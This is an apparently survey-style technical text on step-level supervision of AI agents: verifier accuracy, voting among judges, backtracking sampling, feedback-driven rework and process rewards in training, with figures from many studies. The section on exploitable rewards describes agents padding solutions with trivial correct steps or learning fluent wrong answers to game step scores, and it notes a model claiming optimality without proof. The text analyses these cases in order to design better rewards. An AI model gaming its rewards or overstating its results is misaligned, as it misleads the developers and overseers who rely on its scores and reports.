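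A supervisor who keeps the same tests while the agent improves should therefore expect fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them to get through. Iyengar found that checkers that give scores can avoid this if the passing threshold is adjusted for each agent. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from its 8B version. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about as many as expected by chance.

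### Asking several checkers

Factories that must avoid defects often inspect the same item more than once. Maisano and colleagues give turbine blades, microchips and fine watches as examples, and describe inspectors who don't know one another's verdicts. The factory needs a rule for combining those verdicts. Under a majority rule, an item passes if most inspectors accept it, and under a unanimity rule, only if all of them do.

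Suppose three independent inspectors each have τ = 0.95 and f = 0.2. The table applies their combined verdicts to the 50-step task.

| Rule | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 95% | 20% | 31% |
| Majority of three | 99% | 10% | 56% |
| All three must accept | 86% | 0.8% | 95% |

Maisano and colleagues prefer the majority rule, because unanimity rejects too many good lots unless the inspectors are very accurate. For an agent that can redo a step easily, unanimity is much better. *Impact of inspection errors on performance measures* (1996) describes plans that repeat the whole inspection of critical components, with the number of repeats chosen to minimise the total cost of false acceptances, false rejections and inspections.

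All this assumes that the inspectors make independent mistakes, which language models often do not. Iyengar worked out exactly when a majority vote among more judges makes things worse. Let Tₖ be the chance that a majority of k judges accepts a right answer, and Fₖ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Using k judges instead of one lowers the precision ceiling if and only if:

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

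That is, the vote must increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Voting amplifies whatever most judges believe, so this happens when many wrong answers convince most of them.

In Iyengar's example, a judge has a 75% chance of accepting each of the more convincing wrong answers, which make up 60% of all wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting each of the others. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. A majority vote among very many judges accepts 60%, because it accepts all the convincing ones and none of the others. Suppose also that every judge accepts the same 90% of right answers, so voting doesn't change which of those are accepted. If 40% of the agent's answers are right, the precision ceiling falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with many.

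Iyengar tested the condition on the verdicts of eight language models that had judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one judge call to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The share rose proportionally more for wrong answers, so the condition holds. The nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling and the measured success rate hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers had convinced at least six of the eight judges. On this test, the extra calls therefore mostly wasted money rather than posing a serious danger.

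On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions. With 64 attempts per question, the success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. Iyengar's theory doesn't predict which of these results a new task will give, so a supervisor has to measure the effect on a labelled sample.

The evidence on repeated checks of single steps is also mixed. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had one model check each step of a mathematical solution 16 times and took a majority vote. The vote agreed with their own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used much harder problems, mostly Olympiad proofs, and found that voting among up to 16 quick verdicts from gpt-oss-20B barely helped. Letting the same model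 reason for longer before each verdict raised its score from 60 to 71 out of 100. Perhaps a checker's mistakes on easier problems are mostly occasional lapses, which a vote can correct, while on harder problems it misses the same flaw every time unless it reasons for longer.

### Small errors along a chain

A verifier's scores can mislead an agent over a long task even if every score is nearly right. Rohatgi and colleagues call this error amplification. In the method they study first, the score of unfinished work estimates its chance of success. The system chooses each step with a probability proportional to the product of the agent's own probability of writing that step and the score of the work with the step added. If the scores are exact, this produces the agent's own distribution with the failures removed, which is what the supervisor wants.

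Their first example shows how a small bias accumulates. An agent writes a string of a's, b's and c's at random, and any string without a c is acceptable. Correct strings should contain roughly equal numbers of a's and b's. Suppose the verifier overrates unfinished strings ending in a by 10% and is otherwise exact. The system then writes an a 52.4% of the time. Nobody would notice this in a string of 100 symbols, where the number of a's varies by about five either way by chance. In a string of 10,000 symbols, the system writes about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, and chance accounts for only about 50 either way. Almost every string then has so many a's that an unbiased process would almost never produce one like it. The strings are all still correct but less varied, which matters if, for example, the agent is writing test cases that should cover a wide range of inputs.

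In the second example, the verifier is one step late, which makes the output worse. The agent writes zeros and ones at random, and the supervision is meant to raise the share of ones to about 73%. The verifier gives each unfinished string the correct score for the same string without its last symbol. This score is never wrong by more than a factor of two. But adding a 0 and adding a 1 get the same score, so the scores don't favor ones, and the system writes them only half the time.

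The late score is still useful, because after the next symbol it shows whether the previous one was good. A system that only moves forward cannot use this, since it cannot remove the previous symbol. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose VGB, an algorithm that sometimes deletes the latest step. It generalises a method Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for a different kind of sampling problem.

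VGB treats all possible unfinished solutions as a tree, in which each step leads to a new branch, and takes a random walk on it. Half the time it stays where it is, which is a technical device that helps the walk settle down. Otherwise it moves to a neighbouring point, chosen with these weights:

- for each possible next step, the agent's probability of writing it times the score of the work with that step added;
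- for deleting the latest step, the score of the current work.

In the example with the late verifier, a moving walk goes back 65% of the time if the last symbol is a 0 and 41% of the time if it is a 1. The system therefore deletes zeros more often than ones, so ones become more common.

The weights also make the walk's results insensitive to bad scores in the middle of a task. In the long run, the walk moves from a piece of work to its continuation as often as it moves back. How often it makes each of these moves is proportional to the agent's probability of writing that continuation times the continuation's score. A finished solution is linked only to the piece of work it completes, so the walk visits it in proportion to its probability times its final score. If the final scores are exact, finished solutions therefore appear in the right proportions, and wrong scores along the way affect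 only how long the walk takes to reach those proportions.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove two main results about how long the walk takes to settle. The first applies when the final check is exact and every earlier score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. For a task of H steps, the walk then settles after a number of moves roughly proportional to H² × (1 + ε)⁴. It may stop at an unfinished solution, so the system has to repeat it up to about H times. The total number of moves therefore grows roughly as H³. This is slow, but far better than redrawing complete attempts, which can take a number of tries that grows exponentially with H.

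The second result drops the exact final check and requires the scores to be accurate only on average over good solutions. VGB then needs many more moves, in proportion to H⁵, and the guarantee is weaker. It gives nearly every good solution a reasonable share of the probability it should have, so a supervisor who samples enough outputs will find good ones.

The first result requires the verifier to recognise every dead end with certainty, because a dead end has no chance of success and no positive score is within any factor of zero. The checker in the 50-step example does not meet this condition, since it passes a fifth of the wrong steps. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that some more natural conditions, such as a limit on the absolute error of each score, are not enough for any efficient algorithm to succeed. They leave open when ordinary training produces a verifier that meets their conditions.

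Their experiments mostly support the theory on small tasks. With trained verifiers, VGB's output on the a, b and c task was closer to the right distribution than the forward-only method's, and the advantage grew with string length. VGB also found a correct answer faster on a task where some positions were much harder to score than others. The researchers then trained a small language model to complete strings of balanced brackets and tested it on openings that were rare in its training data. For the same number of calls to the model, no standard method they tried was both more accurate and more varied than VGB.

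The results with ordinary text and code were more modest. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB reproduced the right mix of lengths better than the forward-only method, but did about as well on the types of data and the number of distinct tests. When the model had to write sentences without the letter "e", VGB's were more coherent, according to GPT-4o-mini. Most of these gains took extra computation. None of the experiments involved an agent using tools, and such agents often cannot undo a step.

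### How accurate process verifiers are

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan and colleagues tested 20 models on 8,509 steps by agents using tools. The best, a reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash, gave the same label as the human annotators to 81.6% of the steps. Two annotators working separately agreed on 89.1% of steps. A checker that approved every step would score about 63%, based on the published shares of correct steps, and most of the small open-weight models scored lower. Newer models probably do better than any of the 20.

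The same model found the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of the runs. This figure is more relevant for a supervisor who redoes steps, because the supervisor needs to catch the first wrong step. Later mistakes are often easier to see, since they follow from an earlier one and make the run look increasingly odd. The best models also tended to approve too many steps, and they rated as good many steps that annotators considered neutral.

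*Hard2Verify* is a harder test of validity checks. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in solutions by three leading models of 2025, and marked a step wrong if it lacked sufficient justification. GPT-5 was the best of 29 verifiers. Its summary scores, reported by Pandit and colleagues, imply that it was right about 94% of the time on one class of steps (correct or wrong) and 79% on the other. If it erred towards acceptance, as the weaker verifiers did, it accepted about 94% of correct steps (τ) and 21% of wrong ones (f). These are almost exactly the values in the 50-step example.

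Many of the others were far worse. A process reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 78 out of 100 at finding the first error on an older benchmark and 37 on this one. Weaker verifiers accepted nearly everything, including almost all the mistakes, rather than judging more randomly. As a result, f approached 1 and checking had almost no effect.

Pandit and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that the three models that wrote the solutions usually judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. But this is easy to achieve, because a model that approves all its own steps judges exactly as many correctly as it wrote correctly, and any real ability to spot mistakes improves on that. The evidence suggests that checking is somewhat easier than solving, but not that a weak model can reliably check a strong one. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three,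 could not identify the mistakes of the other two.

### When more candidates stop helping

The precision ceiling takes a different form in best-of-N selection, which picks the candidate with the highest score. Iyengar shows that as the number of candidates grows, the success rate approaches the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores. If the verifier gives its highest scores to a particular type of wrong answer, a larger pool is more likely to contain one, and the success rate falls.

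Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, measured how often different verifiers picked a right answer from 32, 64 and 128 candidates. Their results on MATH-500 include all the possible patterns:

| Verifier | 32 candidates | 64 candidates | 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-Verifier-Qwen3-4B (their own) | 73.8% | 76.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.2% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-PRM | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
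| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 38.8% | 36.0% | 33.8% |

The last three are process reward models. The paper's own verifier, which can run code to check calculations, was still improving at 128 candidates. EurusPRM-Stage1 lost five points between 32 and 128 candidates. It also declined on easier grade-school problems, so the fall is unlikely to be chance.

A verifier can also be good on one subject and poor on another. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest combined score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, less often than when a single judge call decided which answers to accept.

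Choosing among more candidates has so far modestly improved agents' results. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* describes a system that generates several possible actions at each step and uses a verifier to choose one. Going from one action to nine raised the success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, which simulates customer service, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, Fan and colleagues had verifiers choose among eight complete runs. The best method picked a successful run for 64.2% of the questions, although 77.4% had at least one successful run.

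## Redoing a step: rejection, explanation and correction

A verifier that chooses among eight finished runs can help only if at least one of them succeeded. A supervisor who rejects a single step can also comment on it, and the agent may then write a step it would rarely have written on its own.

### Four kinds of rework

In the algebra problem from the first section, the agent correctly wrote 5x = 2(3x − 7) and then wrongly wrote 5x = 6x − 7. The supervisor can respond in four ways, each of which tells the agent more than the one before:

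1. Delete the wrong line and have the agent write another, with no sign that anything happened.
2. Say that the last line was wrong.
3. Say where and why it was wrong: "the 2 multiplies the 7 as well".
4. Supply the correct line, 5x = 6x − 14.

The first of these is blind redrawing, which the calculations for the 50-step task assumed. Let π(a | s) be the chance that the agent writes step a from state s. If the agent redraws until a perfect checker accepts, the chance that it ends up with a particular correct step a is:

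π(a | s) / (the sum of π(a′ | s) over all correct steps a′)

The correct steps keep their proportions to one another, and a step that the agent never writes still has no chance. Blind redrawing therefore only selects from what the agent already does in that state. (Over a whole task this can still extend what the system does, as it did in that example. VGB, which deletes steps but never comments on them, also works this way.)

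In the other three cases the supervisor adds a message m, and the agent draws from π(a | s, m) instead. The message can make a step that used to appear once in a thousand tries almost certain, but it can also make the right step less likely.

### How much a verdict can tell the agent

In information theory, a message that picks out one of n equally likely possibilities carries log₂ n bits of information. A pass/fail verdict therefore carries at most one bit, and a choice among N candidates carries at most log₂ N bits.

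Suppose an agent has to file an invoice under the correct account code out of 1,024, and nothing it has read makes any code more likely than the others. The table shows how many tries it needs on average.

| What the supervisor provides | Average tries |
|---|---|
| Verdicts only, with the agent redrawing blindly | 1,024 |
| Verdicts, with the rejected codes left in view so that the agent avoids them | 512.5 |
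| The same, plus a hint that narrows the choice to 32 codes | 16.5 |
| The right code | 1 |

Giving the right code conveys ten bits, since log₂ 1,024 = 10, and ends the search at once. Searching by verdicts takes so long because each verdict carries far less than the one bit it could. If a guess is right with probability p, the verdict on it carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This equals one bit when p is a half, but only about 0.01 bits when p is 1/1,024, because the verdict is almost certain to be "wrong". Choosing among eight different codes could carry three bits, but the right code is among the eight less than 1% of the time.

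The length of a message also limits how much it can help. A message of b bits can multiply an agent's chance of success by at most 2ᵇ. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability q after receiving the supervisor's message. Without a supervisor, someone could pick one of the 2ᵇ possible messages at random and give the agent that. It would match the supervisor's message with probability 1/2ᵇ, so the agent would succeed with probability at least q/2ᵇ.

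The same argument applies to a series of verdicts, because an agent can guess each one. A single verdict can at most double the chance of success, but 50 verdicts could in principle multiply it by about a million billion, which is why checking every step can save so much work. By contrast, one four-bit hint cannot greatly extend what an agent can do, because with a perfect check of the result, 16 complete attempts, one for each possible hint, would do at least as well as one attempt with the hint.

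Bits here measure the agent's uncertainty, which does not always come from a missing fact. The algebra problem already determines its answer, so in principle "the 2 multiplies the 7 as well" adds no new fact, but it helps by changing what the agent is likely to write next.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves more generally that, under suitable assumptions, learning from feedback in words is never harder than learning from rewards alone, and in some environments it is exponentially more efficient. These assumptions include that the feedback is unbiased and that the agent can interpret it, and neither is certain when one language model criticises another.

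### Detecting, locating and correcting

To correct its own work, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step and write a better one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, January 2026) tested these abilities separately. Three models attempted 500 of the harder word problems in GSM8K and then reviewed their incorrect solutions. In the last column, the model also received its own earlier guess about which step was faulty.

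| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Detecting an error and correcting it seem to be largely separate abilities. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its wrong solutions but corrected 43, presumably because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer even when the model hasn't noticed its mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised most of its errors but corrected only about as many as Haiku did. Its high detection rate may not show that it can tell wrong solutions from right ones, since Li measured detection only on wrong solutions, where a model that rejected everything would score 100%.

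Two of the three models Li tested corrected far fewer errors when given hints about the location of the error. Li concludes that the hints hurt the third model, DeepSeek-Chat, as well, but it corrected eight errors with the hint and five without it. Those numbers do not support Li's conclusion, and they are too small to show a benefit. The hints came from the models themselves, so many probably pointed to the wrong step, and the experiment does not show what an accurate hint would do.

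Li also proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder for them to fix than arithmetic slips. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. DeepSeek-Chat's lower correction rate is based on five successes, and the models classified their own errors. All three models are old and weak by current standards.

### Explanations compared with fresh attempts

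An agent that receives an explanation also gets another try, which helps on its own. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the two effects with a design borrowed from drug trials. Small coding models wrote short Python programs and tried again, up to eight times, whenever a program failed its tests. Some retries started over from the original task. Others included a placebo, made up of the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong. The table shows the share of 378 tasks that each Qwen model eventually solved, by parameter count.

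| What the model saw when it retried | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test result | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Blind redrawing worked best for the two smaller models and about as well as the best method for the largest, and it always used the fewest tokens. Adding the test results (the failing input and the expected and actual outputs) to the bare notice made no measurable improvement.

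Verma attributes this to anchoring. With the failed program in context, between a third and two-thirds of the models' retries were almost identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. The message shifted the distribution of attempts towards the mistake.

The apparent result of such an experiment depends on the control. Test results appeared to raise the smallest model's success rate by 12 percentage points compared with no retries, but lowered it by 6 points compared with the same number of fresh attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) makes the same point about Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. Three rounds take seven calls to the model, so the fair comparison is with a vote among seven independent answers. In that comparison, voting did better for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

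Anchoring also does less harm to stronger models. Across six configurations from two model families, Verma found that the penalty for seeing the failed program shrank almost in step with the rise in the model's first-attempt success rate. Strong models might therefore benefit from explanations that weak ones cannot use.

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that explaining a failure helps a model correct it. Twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and several recent Claude models, wrote programs to solve optimisation problems by a prescribed method, and a judge model read the code to check that they had followed it. Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. A fresh attempt from the original task succeeded in 67 of these cases, while a retry with the old code and written advice, based on the error output or the judge's reasons, succeeded in 94. After ten attempts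 the difference had almost disappeared, with 110 cases solved by fresh attempts and 117 by retries with advice.

The advice worked best when the judge could name the defect. The next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases after the judge explained how a program departed from the method, but in 25 of 64 when the only feedback was that the solution was not good enough. The two kinds of feedback followed different kinds of failure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. One model, Claude Sonnet 5, also accounts for much of the overall advantage, because it repeatedly called solutions optimal without proving it.

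On one of these problems, Claude Sonnet 5 made the same unproven claim in all ten fresh attempts. After reading advice based on the judge's explanation, it immediately added the missing check. The original instructions had already stated the rule, so the model had the information but had been very unlikely to act on it, and resampling did not help.

*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) describes a similar contrast for separate actions. GPT-6 Astra ran out of time on a robot-control task that involved watering a plant with a spray bottle, then tried twice more from the same starting position. Both times it was told that the previous attempt had failed and shown three of the actions it had attempted, but it received a critique of those actions only once. Without the critique, it pulled the trigger while the bottle pointed away from the plant, but with the critique it turned the nozzle towards the plant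 and completed the task. This is only one pair of runs, but it directly compares the second and third kinds of rework.

Lessons from a failure can also stop being useful. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), agents that reread their reflections on earlier failures scored one or two percentage points higher than agents with no memory on the second to fourth attempts at a set of questions. By the fifth attempt, the agents with no memory led, 50% to 49%. The differences are tiny, but they fit Verma's account, in which an agent that starts over sometimes finds what it would have missed by revising its earlier attempt.

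### Supervisors in running tasks

Agents that use tools are a harder test, because the supervisor has to intervene before anyone knows the outcome. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) compared selection with explanation on 165 web tasks. Its process reward model writes a checklist of subgoals for each task and judges every proposed action against it. When GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions at each step and the reward model picked one, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 34.5%. When the agent instead used the reward model's written feedback to revise an action after the score had dropped, the success rate rose to only 27.9%.

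Selection had more computing to work with, since the agent wrote five actions at every step, so this does not show that feedback is less useful. Kim and colleagues did run a good control for selection. With GPT-4o-mini itself picking among the five actions, the success rate was 24.2%, so nearly all the gain came from the verifier's judgement and not from the extra candidates. Their verifier also cost about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini in the same role. They ran no control in which the agent revised its actions equally often without feedback. (*AgentPRM* (2025), which scores actions for immediate progress and long-term promise, also reports large savings from guided sampling, at over eight times the computing efficiency of its baselines.)

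*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained small critic models to advise larger coding agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic read the work so far and wrote a short comment on the agent's strategy, for example, that it was repeating a failed command. On the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the best of the trained critics for each of six agents raised that agent's solve rate by 5.6 to 16 percentage points.

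The effect on cost varied. With a trained critic, Qwen3-Next-80B solved 25.2% of the problems, up from 20.0%, and the total cost per problem fell from 8 cents to 3 because the agent needed fewer steps. Extra computing therefore cannot explain the gain. When Claude Opus 4.6 advised a weaker agent, Qwen3-32B, the share solved rose from 8.8% to 26.8%, but the cost per problem rose from 5 cents to 28.

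Gandhi and colleagues compared their trained critics with untrained ones, which usually helped much less, but not with unadvised agents that had the same budget. For Qwen3-32B, five unadvised attempts would cost about 25 cents, and if all the problems were equally hard, at least one attempt would succeed on 37% of them. The real figure would be lower, but it could still exceed 26.8%. The result shows that advice made the agent much better at a single attempt, but leaves open whether it enabled the agent to solve problems it couldn't solve in repeated attempts without advice.

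In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control on three kinds of tool use: operating simulated apps (AppWorld), doing household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld) and shopping online (WebShop). They took 1,864 recorded runs by two agents, went back to every step except the last, inserted a message and let the agent continue to the end. They tried four kinds of message, then trained monitors to decide which runs to interrupt and where. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added for one agent, Gemma-4-31B, when the monitor could see the finished run before choosing a step to go back to.

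| Message | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own reflection on its progress | 0.8 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| A critique with a corrected next step | 2.2 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| The next action, written by a stronger model | 1.9 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| A diagnosis, suggested actions and notes on common failures | 4.5 | 10.7 | 5.5 |

A ready-made step from a stronger model helped less than a diagnosis with general notes. This may be because a single correct action doesn't make the agent's later mistakes less likely, whereas the notes stay in its context for the rest of the task.

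The control was a bare rewind, in which the agent continued from the same step with no message. On ALFWorld, it accounted for about half of Gemma's 10.7-point gain and a third of Qwen3.6-35B's 25.9-point gain. On AppWorld, it accounted for none of Gemma's gain. Most of the improvement in these cases therefore came from the message's content. However, the agents ran at temperature 0, so rewinding produced less variety than ordinary resampling would, and the control was probably weaker than it looks. Writing the message made up between 4% and 19% of the total cost of an intervention on AppWorld, and rerunning the task made up most of the rest.

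Interrupting a run that was going well did harm, much as moving the funnel did in Deming's experiment. Among AppWorld runs that would otherwise have succeeded, a message at a random step lowered the success rate by up to 14 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. Li and colleagues therefore limited how often the monitor could interrupt successful runs.

They also found that the best place to intervene is often not where the error is. In runs that a message could rescue, messages helped most in the middle, while the first step a judge marked as wrong usually came in the last third. Intervening at steps judged wrong even helped less than intervening at steps judged correct. A supervisor who waits for a clear mistake may therefore act too late.

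### Whose ability it is

A sceptic can object that when a supervisor supplies the correct step, any success belongs to the supervisor. In an experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, the share of problems Qwen3-32B solved rose from 26.8% to 40.6% when Claude Opus 4.6 gave it detailed advice instead of comments on strategy. In 23 of 50 sampled problems, Qwen copied more than 30% of the lines in its final patch from the detailed advice, compared with one problem when the advice was general. Gandhi and colleagues call this "backseat driving". Opus would probably have solved more problems working alone.

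The reply is that a user gets the combined system, and what that system can do is the same whoever deserves the credit. This seems right for anyone who wants the software fixed or needs to know how dangerous the system could be. But it doesn't help a developer work out whether a cheaper supervisor would do, or whether the agent contributes anything the supervisor could not do alone.

Advice can also improve an agent that is more capable than its adviser. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a critic with 4 billion parameters by rewarding it whenever the agent it advised succeeded. The tasks were questions that require evidence from several passages. The critic raised the success rate of Kimi K3, a much stronger model, from 38.6% to 51.0%, while Kimi K3's own criticism lowered it to 30.2%. The critic's base model answered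 only 21.6% of the questions by itself.

Part of the trained critic's contribution may come from having learned to solve the questions itself, since the same small model reached 49.7% when Polezhaev and colleagues trained it to answer them directly. They warn that on self-contained tasks, such as mathematics, a critic trained this way may learn to solve the problem and have the agent copy the solution. They did not compare their critic, at an equal computing budget, with verifiers that only give scores.

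To divide the credit, an experimenter could save the agent's state at many steps and continue from each under the following conditions, with the same total budget for each:

- blind redrawing;
- a notice that the last step failed;
- a critique of similar length written for a different task;
- an accurate explanation that contains no part of the solution;
- the correct step.

The supervisor would also attempt the same tasks alone. Any gain from a critique taken from a different task would come from the interruption itself, and any additional gain from the accurate explanation would come from its content. Any further gain from the correct step would come from work that the supervisor did and the agent could not do even with the explanation. Repeating the tasks without the supervisor would show whether the agent had kept any of the gain.

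An experimenter with access to the agent's probabilities can also measure how much a supplied step adds. A correct step that the agent would have written with probability π(a | s) supplies −log₂ π(a | s) bits. That is one bit if the agent would have written it half the time, and ten bits if once in 1,024 tries. The calculation has to count every equivalent wording as the same step, or an unusual phrase would look like a large contribution.

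Even this experiment may not show how to divide all the credit between the agent and the supervisor. Suppose the agent alone solves 20% of the tasks, the supervisor alone solves 10%, and together they solve 50%. Adding the supervisor to the agent gains 30 percentage points, while adding the agent to the supervisor gains 40. Averaging each one's contribution over the two orders credits 30 points to the agent and 20 to the supervisor, but this split is only a convention. At least 20% of the tasks are solved only when the two work together.

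## Training an agent on step-level feedback

Correcting an agent while it runs doesn't change the model, so the supervisor has to do it again on the next task. Training can make the improvement last. The developer has the agent attempt many tasks, turns the judgments of its steps into rewards, and adjusts the model to make rewarded steps more likely.

A modest gain per step has a large effect on a long task. If training raises an agent's success rate from 80% to 90% on each of 50 steps, its chance of completing them all unaided and without a mistake rises from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 194.

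### From verdicts to rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definitions. An outcome reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward adds up a score for each step:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The training method then has to turn rewards into changes in the model. In GRPO, a widely used method, the agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, often 8 or 16. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, and the group has average reward r̄ and standard deviation σ, the attempt's advantage is:

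Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

The method makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose the reward depends only on the outcome and one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds. That attempt has an advantage of +3.9, and each failed one has −0.26. An attempt that was right for 49 steps and wrong on the last gets the same −0.26 as one that was wrong throughout, and the method applies it to all 50 steps.

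*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when all the attempts in a group fail, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. The group then has no effect on the model, although these are the tasks the agent most needs to learn.

If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each of 50 steps right, a group of 16 attempts contains a complete success only about 0.02% of the time, or once in 4,400 groups. A step verifier can still judge all 800 steps in the group, about 160 of which are wrong. Even if it stops at the first mistake in each attempt, as Lightman and colleagues' labellers did, it judges about 80 steps per group, 64 right and 16 wrong. Most of these are early steps, since only about 1% of attempts get through 20 steps without a mistake. Training would therefore improve the beginning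 of the task first, and later steps would receive more feedback as more attempts reached them without a mistake.

How badly the agent needs step rewards depends on how good it already is:

| Success rate per step | Complete success in one attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0014% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 72% |
| 99% | 61% | almost 100% |

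Outcome rewards go from nearly useless at 80% to plentiful at 95%. A developer might therefore need step rewards only until the agent succeeds often enough to learn from outcome rewards. Starting the agent on shorter or easier tasks could have the same effect.

A method that learns from single steps also needs something to compare each step with. *FaithMed* (2026) trains agents that search for medical evidence and then answer questions. It groups steps taken in similar situations with similar evidence, and scores each step against a list of criteria. A search gets a positive reward if it meets the criteria better than the other steps in its group.

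### Rewards that the agent can exploit

A poorly chosen step reward can teach the agent to write steps that look good but don't help it reach the right answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares reward schemes for small language models, defines the process reward as the share of steps that are correct. An attempt with eight correct steps out of ten scores 0.8. If the agent adds 40 trivial but correct steps, the score rises to 0.96, though the answer is no more likely to be right. A reward based on the number of correct steps is even easier to exploit, since the same padding raises it from 8 to 48.

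Step scores can also give a failed attempt with 49 correct steps out of 50 almost as much reward as a success, so the agent may learn to write fluent solutions that end in a wrong answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by subtracting the failed attempts' average step score from each failed attempt's score. Failed attempts that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would then receive +0.1, 0 and −0.1. The adjusted scores still rank the failures but average zero, so they cannot reward failure overall. *VeriGate* similarly aims to add the detail of step scores while keeping the reliability of a final check.

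Rewarding progress, the change in some chosen solver's chance of success, removes the incentive for padding. Let V₀ be that chance before the first step, V₁ the chance after it, and so on up to Vₙ, which is 1 if the finished attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. The total progress in an attempt is:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

All the middle terms cancel. A trivial line earns no reward. Because V₀ is the same for every attempt at the task, the agent can maximise its total reward only by getting the right answer as often as possible.

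Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this. The behaviour that earns the most progress also earns the best outcomes, whichever solver defines progress, even a poor one. When the estimates of progress contain errors, the agent can fall short of the best outcome. The possible shortfall grows with the size of the errors and the length of the task, and also if the agent reaches situations that were rare in the data used to check the estimates.

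They also prove that the same is not true of the raw chance of success, which many developers use as a step reward. For example, suppose a task has two steps and the agent can choose between two plans. Plan A always works if the agent gets the second step right. The agent can learn to do this, but the solver used to estimate the chance of success picks that step by tossing a coin. Plan B works 80% of the time whatever happens at the second step.

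| | Reward for step 1 | Reward for step 2 | Total | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, raw chance | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Plan B, raw chance | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 80% |

An agent that maximises the raw chance chooses Plan B, which is worse. An agent rewarded for progress would total 1 − V₀ with Plan A and 0.8 − V₀ with Plan B, so it chooses Plan A. In the case Jia and colleagues construct for their proof, the agent trained on raw chances loses at least a third of the largest possible reward.

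### Whether finished results contain enough information

Jia and colleagues prove that, in one setting, an agent does not need far more data to learn from outcomes than from steps. The learner must find the best behaviour from a fixed collection of attempts. Under process supervision, it sees the reward for every step, while under outcome supervision it sees only the total for each attempt. Provided that the data cover the right situations, outcome supervision is statistically no harder, up to factors that are polynomial in the number of steps.

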